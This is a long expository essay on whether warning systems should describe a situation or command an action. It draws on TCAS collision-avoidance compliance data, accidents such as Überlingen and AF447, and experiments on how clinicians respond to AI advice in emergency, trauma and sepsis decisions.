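Airline crews have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in regular service since June 1990. It warns them of a possible collision in two steps. First, a traffic advisory, which is a status display, announces "traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a map. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory, which is a command display, tells the pilot what to do, for example "climb, climb". Radar has recorded tens of thousands of these commands, providing evidence of how trained crews respond to them in ordinary work.

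### Fifteen seconds between description and command

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, tracks their distance and height, and estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. In a 2011 booklet, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the basic formula as

t = 3600 · d / v

where d is the distance in nautical miles, v the closing speed in knots and t the time in seconds. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 500 knots have 36 seconds.

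Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the traffic advisory comes at 40 seconds and the resolution advisory at 25, so the crew has about 15 seconds to look for the other aircraft before the command arrives. At cruising altitude the thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds, and just above 1,000 feet they are 25 and 15.

The software assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that starts in level flight will then have moved about 460 feet after 25 seconds. If the pilot hesitates for another five seconds, it will have moved only about 335 feet, slightly less than the designers' 350-foot separation target at that height. Under the break-even rule, this kind of time pressure favours commands.

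Some resolution advisories are prohibitions, like the limits in the icing simulator. These advisories mark a range of vertical speeds in red, and the pilot can choose any speed outside it.

### Why two crews need matching instructions

Suppose two crews at the same height see each other on their displays, and each decides alone whether to climb or descend. If each climbs with probability p, they move in the same direction with probability

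p² + (1 − p)²

The chance that both crews make the same choice is 50% when each climbs half the time. If pilots share a habit and climb 80% of the time, it rises to 68%. A better map would not help, because each crew already knows where the other aircraft is but not what the other crew will do. A rule agreed in advance, such as "the higher aircraft climbs", would work only if both crews could tell which aircraft was higher.

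TCAS units on different aircraft coordinate their commands by radio. The first unit to detect a threat chooses a direction and sends a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite one. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, and the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, an arbitrary identification number, then reverses its choice.

A status display and a command display are therefore not equivalent here. The command "climb" implies that the other crew's system will not also command a climb, and no description of the traffic contains that information. A crew that descends instead may fly into the other aircraft's escape path, which is worse than doing nothing.

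The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, tells pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone and to follow the resolution advisory, which is the system's command. (ACAS is the international name for TCAS.) The FAA gives the same advice and tells crews to follow the command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. It allows exceptions if obeying would endanger the flight or if the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

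However, coordination matters in a minority of encounters. In a large set of European radar records, both aircraft received a command in 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the others, the argument for obeying the command depends on speed and on the software's ability to project two flight paths better than a pilot can.

According to the FAA, safety studies showed that TCAS would cause some near mid-air collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%. That result depends on crews responding in the way the software was designed for.

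### How often crews follow the command

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of European radar data covering more than nine million flight hours, including 1,032 initial commands that lasted at least eight seconds. By the industry's standard method, crews had followed only 38% of these commands after eight seconds and were moving in the wrong direction in 34%.

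The second figure is misleading. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when the command "level off" arrives will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds later, even if the pilot responds exactly as modelled in the software. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. By this method, crews followed 55% of commands, responded too weakly to another 31%, did not respond to 9%, and went the wrong way in response to only 1%.

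The results also depend on the command. By the second method, crews properly followed 65% of "level off" commands but only 31% of commands to climb or descend. Crews in level flight had the worst record. Of the 38 that received a command to climb or descend, two followed it fully and 24 did not respond within eight seconds.

Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably than the radar data show. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) used an online survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries to estimate that crews do not follow about 11% of resolution advisories. This is close to the 10% of cases in which the radar showed no response or a response in the wrong direction. Pilots were probably reporting the commands they had decided to ignore and leaving out the many they had obeyed slowly or weakly.

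| Evidence | Standard for following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, standard method | Full vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, second method | Vertical speed achievable after 8 seconds | 55% |
| EUROCONTROL survey | Pilot's own report | About 89% |

American radar data show a similar pattern. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an earlier estimate that US crews complied with 41% of climb commands and 59% of descend commands. In their own analysis of 80,955 encounters, they counted a crew as compliant if it reached even 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Five features of the encounter directly predicted the response: the aircraft's vertical speed, whether the command reversed it, whether the command was to climb or descend, the distance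 to the other aircraft, and whether the two were approaching parallel runways.

In the icing simulator, by contrast, pilots seem to have acted on most wrong messages. One likely reason for the difference is that a pilot who receives a TCAS command usually has an opinion already. The pilot may have seen the other aircraft or heard it on the radio, or may know that both are about to level off 1,000 feet apart. That opinion is often right. Londner and Moss report an analysis in which 51% of US resolution advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically.

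An unnecessary TCAS command is a much less serious error than a wrong icing command. Obeying it typically moves the aircraft only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, while ignoring a necessary command can kill everyone on board. Crews can therefore have good reason to obey even when most commands turn out to be unnecessary, although each unnecessary one makes the next less convincing.

### Why crews depart from it

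In the EUROCONTROL survey, when pilots ignored a command without a valid reason, more than 70% of the time it was because they saw what seemed to be the other aircraft. The radar data suggest that such sightings are not the whole explanation. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot in time, crews had fully followed only 11 of 68 climb and descend commands after eight seconds, as measured by the standard method.

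Ambiguous wording caused some of the errors. An older version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when the pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly, and some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. This advisory was the most common kind, making up as much as two-thirds of all resolution advisories. The current version announces "level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre.

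A command can also look wrong. EUROCONTROL describes a crew that ignored a "descend" command because the other aircraft was below them and climbing, and they believed that descending towards it would increase the risk. Such a command could still be right. Suppose the other aircraft is 800 feet below and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, with 25 seconds left. It will rise 1,250 feet and end up 450 feet above the crew's present height. A standard climb would take the crew up about 460 feet, to within about 10 feet of the other aircraft, while a standard descent would leave the two about 910 feet apart.

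Amy Pritchett and John Hansman studied this kind of disagreement in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where a neighbouring aircraft may stray into the pilot's path. *Pilot non-conformance to alerting system commands* reports that, in their first study, participants' alert timing and choice of manoeuvre differed from what collision avoidance systems typically command. The participants were therefore using different criteria, not just reacting more slowly.

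The second study tested a remedy that Pritchett and Hansman call consonance, a match between what the traffic display shows and the logic behind the alert. A map of present positions might show two aircraft safely side by side while the software projects that their paths will cross. A map that also showed the projected paths would show the pilot the reason for the alarm. Each of the 45 participants flew 45 short approaches in a desktop simulator. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) reports that participants agreed with the automatic alerts significantly more often when the display was consonant with them.

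This supports pairing a command with a description, but only if the description shows the basis for the command. An ordinary traffic advisory may not show that. Pilots in the EUROCONTROL survey were not significantly more or less likely to follow the command when a traffic advisory came first, though this result relies on their memories.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a later experiment in which pilots complied, on average, for 96.6% of the time a command was active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, while a training programme worked. This may be compatible with the earlier result, since a new display can leave the basis for the alert as obscure as before. Still, consonance looks like a less dependable fix than it did in 1997.

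Designers can also let the autopilot carry out the command, which makes the system more than a decision aid. According to EUROCONTROL, an autopilot or flight director that can fly the command is the only measure available to a crew that could limit the harm from an incorrect response. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic response raised full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's height. Those commands are among the most likely to look wrong to a pilot.

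### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators (BFU) recorded 71 deaths in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS had issued a climb command to the Tupolev crew and a descend command to the Boeing crew, which would have separated the aircraft. At almost the same time, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend.

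The BFU timeline shows that the Tupolev crew noticed the conflict between their system's command and the controller's instruction. One crew member said, "It says 'climb'", and another said, "He is guiding us down." They followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed their own system's command to descend, so both aircraft descended from 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's system issued an "increase climb" command eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

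The Tupolev crew had to choose between conflicting commands from the controller and TCAS, and neither command came with a reason that would have settled the choice. A line on the display reading "other aircraft instructed to descend" might have settled it. The Boeing crew reported their "TCAS descent" only 13 seconds before the collision, so the controller could not have learned of the conflicting commands from them earlier.

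According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU found the international rules on responding to TCAS resolution advisories ambiguous, and the Swiss air traffic service attracted the widest criticism. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to give a resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction.

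Engineers also changed the software. The earlier version could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other's height. The newer version detects that one crew is not complying and reverses the other crew's command, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain. This gives some protection when one crew disobeys, but only if the other responds quickly to the reversal.

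### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 67 deaths and attributes the collision to systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

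The jet's crew reportedly received a traffic advisory but no command. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed and that its altitude limits prevented a resolution advisory. TCAS suppresses all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and "descend" commands below a slightly higher altitude, because there is little room to manoeuvre near the ground. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. Its crew believed they had the jet in sight, but they were flying above their route's height limit and had missed part of a radio instruction to pass behind the jet.

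The jet's crew therefore had only a status display and a general rule against leaving their assigned path because of a traffic advisory alone. They could look for the helicopter, but they had to do so at night while landing.

The investigators looked at improvements to both kinds of advice. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that a developmental collision avoidance system for helicopters reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 50% in simulation, without changing the altitude limits on the jet's commands. The investigators also favour more detailed spoken descriptions, such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". Pilots who hear such a message know where to look without studying a map, though they would still have to choose a manoeuvre.

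### Air France 447, 2009

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilots, who lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

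During Air France 447's stall, the flight director reappeared, a command display whose bars show the pilot how to pitch and bank the aircraft. The French investigators, the BEA, thought the pilot might have followed its commands to pitch up, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). If so, the pilot followed a harmful instruction while the crew also had a correct description of their situation.

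The evidence for this is indirect. The flight recorder did not store what the flight director showed, so the investigators had to reconstruct it, and nobody can know whether the pilot was looking at the bars. Poor training could also explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. The headline's "slavishly" is therefore too strong.

The BEA still had good reason to recommend a change. According to Agarwal's aviation blog, it wanted European regulators to have Airbus review the flight director so that it would either switch off permanently in a stall or show "appropriate orders". Switching it off resembles how ICEPro's engineers removed most messages during a stall, when their estimates were least dependable. A recovery command would help a confused crew more, but only if the system could identify the stall correctly from damaged data.

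### Differences that the records cannot separate

These accidents could support arguments for either kind of display. At Überlingen, a crew disobeyed a correct command. In Washington, the crew had a description when a command might have helped, and over the Atlantic a pilot may have obeyed a bad command. None of these accidents shows how the same crew would have fared with the other kind of display.

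TCAS uses both status and command displays, but its records cannot isolate the effect of display type. A resolution advisory, which is the command, comes later than a traffic advisory, which reports status, and signals greater danger. Pilots are also told to act on a resolution advisory but not to act on a traffic advisory alone. If they respond more strongly to the command, any of these differences could be the reason, as could the form of the message.

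*TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the EUROCONTROL survey, reports that pilots practise the more demanding commands, such as climbing through the other aircraft's height, only about 30% of the time. They also have few chances to learn on the job. EUROCONTROL cites a rate from one airline of one resolution advisory per 6,500 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Poor compliance with an unusual command may therefore reflect inexperience, distrust of the command, or both.

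The records contain many unnecessary commands but few that would have caused a collision, so they are little help in judging whether crews would notice a dangerous command. Low compliance is not evidence that crews would notice, because crews who respond weakly to good commands may respond the same way to bad ones.

US rules create the closest thing to a natural experiment. They require turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 11 to 30 seats to have TCAS I, a simpler system that gives traffic advisories but no commands, and larger airliners to have the version with commands. But the two groups also differ in size, performance, airports and crew training, so a difference in their collision rates would not show which form of advice was safer.

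## Experiments with doctors and AI advice

Researchers can isolate the effect of the form of advice more easily with doctors than with airline crews, because they can send hundreds of doctors the same written cases and vary only the advice. Three such experiments are relevant to the choice between status and command displays. In the first, clinicians followed biased instructions but not biased descriptions, much as the older laboratory work would suggest. In the other two, doctors who received a recommendation did no worse than those who received information or a looser set of options, although many of the recommendations were wrong.

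### Whether to send the police

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people about a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The man's race and religion were assigned at random, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another.

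One group received no AI advice, and the other four received suggestions from a language model. The model was unbiased for two of these groups. For the other two, the researchers had trained it to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

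The table shows how the man's identity affected the decision to call the police. The figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A ratio of 1 means identity made no difference.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased, prescriptive | Biased, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
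| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased prescriptive advice differ significantly from 1. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

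Adam and colleagues also measured how much the model's suggestions influenced people's decisions. A prescriptive suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74 when the model was unbiased and by 2.82 when it was biased. Flags from the unbiased model had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.57, and flags from the biased model had no detectable effect (0.87). Lay people hardly responded to flags from either model (1.18 for the unbiased model and 0.99 for the biased one).

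The experiment is good evidence that flags influence people less than instructions do. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the difference between 2.82 and 0.87 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that flags helped clinicians tell good advice from bad is much weaker, because the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. For lay people, the simplest reading is that biased flags did no harm because flags had almost no effect.

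Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model's suggestions to call the police seemed too frequent. But clinicians who received the same suggestions as instructions did not discount them, so the form of the advice must have had some effect.

The two forms were not exact counterparts, because participants with prescriptive advice received a message on every call, while those with descriptive advice saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. An absent flag is easy to overlook and gives less reassurance than a message recommending medical help. A "risk of violence" can also be small, so participants who saw the flag still had to decide how much risk justified calling the police. Because the calls had no agreed right answer, the experiment measured unequal treatment and cannot show whether either form of unbiased advice improved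 decisions.

### Timed decisions about injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI support under time pressure. Their 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, came from six American hospital systems. Each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. A recorded voice reported the findings over about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 seconds to decide.

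Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, highlighting abnormal values and changes over time. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a predicted risk and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

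Participants were more often correct when the AI gave them both information and a recommendation than when they had no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). Information alone did not clearly help (1.26, p = 0.33). Adding a recommendation to the information did not make a significant difference either (1.44, p = 0.15), so the improvement can't be clearly credited to the recommendation. The test of information alone was weaker because each participant used that display in only three cases.

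The comparison does not isolate the effect of naming an action, because the fuller display added both a recommendation and a risk prediction, which is a description. The simpler display mainly gathered and highlighted findings without offering a diagnosis, so it was closer to the first stage of automation than to a status display such as "tailplane ice".

Part of the fuller display's advantage was present before any recommendation appeared. Of the final answers participants gave while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct with the fuller display, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% with no AI. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the early group excludes people who corrected a mistake after reading the recommendation. By a rough count, adding the switched answers back to that group lowers the 64% only to about 61%. The rest of the gap may be chance, or participants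 may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation at the end.

Whether the recommendation was right or wrong had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.47), mainly because it came so late. Wrong recommendations accompanied 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In another 31, the participant already had the right answer when it appeared, and they abandoned that answer in only two cases. Correct recommendations had somewhat more influence. Participants held a wrong answer in 66 cases when a correct recommendation appeared, and they changed to the right one in 15 of those.

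These figures give a hit rate of 23% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. The participants were even more reluctant to change their minds than the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, whose rates were 34% and 20%, but perhaps better at choosing when to do so. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because there were only two false alarms. In 12 further decisions, participants gave their first answer only after seeing a wrong recommendation, and six of those answers matched it. A recommendation may be much more dangerous to someone who has not yet decided, although 12 decisions are too few to establish that.

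Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance or because they did not know how the system had been trained. Some also worried about the legal consequences of going against a recorded recommendation. Participants had fewer concerns about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that such a display can also mislead, by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving out one that nobody has collected yet.

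### Poor advice on complex sepsis cases

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, so some patients later need diuretics to remove it. Patients with heart or kidney disease may tolerate one treatment badly, and experts often disagree about what to do next.

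Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that looks up the 100 most similar past situations and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. They first compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better overall on a statistical estimate that combined survival with changes in organ function. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely, and these are the cases in which doctors are most likely to want help.

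The researchers therefore tested the advice on six complex cases, with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans, and got no AI advice on one case picked at random. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's output, had rated every plan from 1 to 7. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

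The physicians received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the looser forms to leave more room for independent judgement and so limit the harm from poor advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
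| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). No form of advice differed significantly from no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

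Sivaraman and colleagues originally planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal choices. That analysis gives the same pattern with smaller differences. The odds ratio for a single recommendation against no advice falls to 1.22, and its advantage over showing options to avoid is barely significant (p = 0.049). The trial is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation improves decisions in complex cases, but better evidence that a mostly wrong recommendation need not make them worse.

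That result is surprising given the icing experiment, in which pilots did worse with an aid that was right 70% of the time than with no aid. The sepsis recommendation was optimal only about a third of the time, yet physicians who received it did at least as well as unaided physicians.

### Adapting advice instead of accepting it

To find out how the physicians had avoided the harm, the researchers placed the treatment plans on a grid, with the fluid decision on one axis and the vasopressor decision on the other. A plan was "adjacent" to the recommended one if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other. In the example below, the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor.

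| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | other | adjacent | recommended | adjacent |
| One vasopressor | other | other | adjacent | other |
| Several vasopressors | other | other | other | other |

Physicians could also choose conditional plans, such as giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if the fluid did not work. The model could not recommend such plans.

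Unaided physicians chose the plan that the AI would have recommended 8.0% of the time. With the recommendation in front of them, physicians chose it 26.8% of the time, and the size of the increase did not depend significantly on whether the advice was good. If acceptance had been the only effect, the poor advice should have lowered their results. About a fifth of the physicians who would otherwise have chosen another plan switched to the recommended one, so the accept-or-reject model of Berger and colleagues predicts a change in accuracy of

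0.20 × (0.318 − 0.471) ≈ −0.03

Simply accepting the advice would have lowered the share of optimal choices to about 44%, whereas the physicians reached 56.3%. Chance may explain some of the 12-point gap, but simple acceptance cannot explain any of it.

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the better result to "advice adaptation", in which a doctor moves towards the advice without taking all of it. When the advice was poor, the share of plans adjacent to it rose from 25.5% among unaided physicians to 38.8% among those given a recommendation. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. With poor advice, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. In one case, the share of physicians who chose a conditional vasopressor plan, which the AI could not have suggested, rose by 24 percentage points.

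The researchers conclude that physicians adapted the advice according to its quality. But much of the evidence would also fit if every physician simply moved one square towards the recommendation, whether it was good or bad. In the cases with good advice, about half of unaided physicians were already on an adjacent square, so one step would take them onto the recommended plan and the adjacent share would fall. In the cases with poor advice, most started further away, so the same step would take many of them onto an adjacent square and the adjacent share would rise. The physicians would appear to be judging the quality of the advice without doing so. A record of what each physician intended before seeing the recommendation would help to settle this, but the trial compared different physicians' choices.

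The analysis of adaptation was also exploratory. The researchers added it after collecting the data, to explain the main result, and it is based on six cases. Researchers would have to predict the pattern before running a new trial.

Earlier work makes the basic idea plausible, though. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they used AI recommendations to treat simulated sepsis patients. Seven ignored the AI throughout, three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it, and two relied on it in every case. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, changing the dose, or agreeing with a drug but first waiting a couple of hours to see whether fluids worked. Recording only whether each clinician followed the recommendation would have missed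 most of this.

Only seven physicians in the 2026 trial, five of whom had the single recommendation, described the recommendation as a prompt to think again. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." In a more systematic comparison, physicians with a single recommendation were also more likely than the others to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. In a related study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed 25 physicians and found that AI information could influence them in ways that acceptance and rejection do not capture, such as by helping them resolve contradictory findings or leading them to consider an alternative.

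The looser forms of advice seem to have prompted less of this. Physicians given options to consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and showed no clear sign of distinguishing good lists from poor ones. Some were frustrated when the listed options contradicted each other. Physicians given options to avoid usually would not have chosen them anyway, so they learned little from the warning. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

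### No description to compare with

The sepsis trial challenges the assumption that command displays with less authority are safer than those with more. It does not contradict the finding that descriptions are safer than instructions, because all three forms of advice it tested named treatments. A status display might have read "this patient is unlikely to respond to more fluid", leaving the physician to choose a plan.

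A radiology experiment suggests that the same may be true of descriptions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians received either a language model's standard output or a list of possible diagnoses. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians with the standard output followed it in 25% to 31% of cases. Those with the list followed it in 63% to 80%, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a single answer narrowed attention. Perhaps a list looks more thorough, so readers trust the first item more.

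Descriptions can mislead doctors in other settings too, but it is hard to say how often. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 57% of consultations when they could see the suggestion and in 40% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Not all of the 57% reflects overreliance, because many of the same cases were evidently hard for both the AI and the doctors.

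### Opposite choices and neighbouring ones

A doctor can adapt advice only if the task allows a response between accepting and rejecting it. Adam and colleagues' participants had to choose between sending medical help and sending the police, even when a recommendation only half persuaded them. Pilots faced a similar choice, since wing ice and tailplane ice require opposite responses. On the sepsis grid, however, a half-persuaded physician could give a little more fluid.

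Results from other tasks fit this explanation reasonably well. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, most of them nurses, could only accept or reject each recommendation. They accepted half of the wrong ones, 374 out of 748. The study had no unaided group, so it is unclear how many of those errors they would have made without the recommendations.

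In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose among antidepressants. Their average accuracy was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with incorrect ones. Only the fall with incorrect recommendations was significant. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the recommendations would have to be correct more than about 68% of the time to improve on no advice. Although there are many antidepressants, they have no order, so a clinician who half accepts a recommendation cannot choose a drug partway towards it, as they could with a fluid dose.

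Partial acceptance is not always safe. Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour and always moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice. A suggestion of 200 millilitres raises the dose only to 110, but a mistaken suggestion of 1,000 raises it to 190. In the sepsis trial, a partial move often helped because the best plan often lay close to the poor recommendation. When the advice points in the wrong direction, any move towards it makes the decision worse.

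The trauma experiment fits this pattern less well. Participants made yes-or-no decisions, so they could not adapt the advice, yet wrong recommendations did little harm. The timing of the advice probably explains this better than the range of answers available.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

Time pressure alone does not explain the conflicting results. The trauma participants had the strictest time limit and seldom switched to a wrong recommendation. The sepsis physicians, who took a median of 106 seconds per case, also coped well with poor advice. Biased instructions swayed Adam and colleagues' participants, who faced no comparable countdown.

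Whether people have reached their own view before they see the advice seems to matter more. Most of the trauma participants had, as had the 38 intensive care doctors studied by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. These doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated hospital room, read its chart and monitor, and prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor before they saw an AI recommendation, which was unsafe in two of the six cases. They were under no time pressure.

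The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if the figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones, so some of their resistance was a general reluctance to hand over the decision. Even so, they distinguished safe from unsafe instructions far better than the pilots in the icing simulator seem to have distinguished correct from incorrect ones.

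This supports withholding a recommendation until the user has made an initial decision. But the sepsis trial did not require physicians to decide before seeing the advice, and the single recommendation still did no detectable harm. Forming a view first may therefore be one of several protections.

### Expertise and visible errors

Expertise does not seem to reliably protect people from being swayed by AI advice. In the police experiment, biased instructions swayed clinicians about as much as lay people, although deciding whether a caller might become violent is outside many clinicians' usual work. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for sepsis patients, which is part of their job. AI suggestions shifted their doses significantly, and adding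 an explanation made no further difference. Years of experience were barely related to how closely the doctors followed the AI. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior doctors stopped 79%, a difference that was not significant.

All of these intensive care doctors knew the task, however, so the studies provide little evidence about how a novice would perform. A doctor who doesn't know what a reasonable vasopressor dose is has no basis for adjusting a recommended one, and may have to accept or reject it whole. In the sepsis trial, 92% of the specialists had worked in intensive care for at least five years, so its result may not extend to a junior doctor covering the ward at night.

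The kind of error probably matters too. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme dose. Unlike a pilot told to retract the flaps, a doctor can recognise this kind of error from the recommendation alone. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that this is roughly what happened. They looked at the AI's screen more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they did not look more often at the patient's chart or monitor.

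Bias is harder to see than an extreme dose. A suggestion to call the police may look reasonable on any single call, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many calls about similar men of different races. Participants in the police experiment each saw eight different calls, so they could not make that comparison, however carefully they read each one. The flags reduced the effect of the bias by making the model less influential, but they also reduced the influence of the unbiased model.

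Nearly all of these experiments measured decisions about patients on paper or in a simulator. A trial with 12,032 surgical patients also measured outcomes. *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014) describes how anaesthetists in one group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, with no recommendation about treatment. They gave about twice as many preventive drugs as their colleagues and matched the drugs more closely to the risk, but their patients were no less likely to have nausea and vomiting. The status display would have appeared effective in a vignette study, which measures only decisions.

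## Experiments on the wording of advice, from car warnings to chatbots

Early studies of car warnings usually varied the content of the advice as well as its phrasing, so they are better evidence about commands and descriptions than about tone.

### Orders and notices in a driving simulator

The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1997) describes an experiment by Lee, Gore, Campbell and others on how a car should warn its driver. Thirty-two people, half under 30 and half over 65, drove a simple simulator built into the body of a real car. For each hazard, the car gave either a command, such as "merge left", or a notification, such as "lane closed for construction". In 1999, Lee, Gore and Campbell published an article comparing these two kinds of message.

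These are a command display and a status display. The commands also carried less information. "Reduce speed" covered curves, crosswalks and ice, so a driver who heard it did not know whether to look out for a pedestrian or avoid braking hard.

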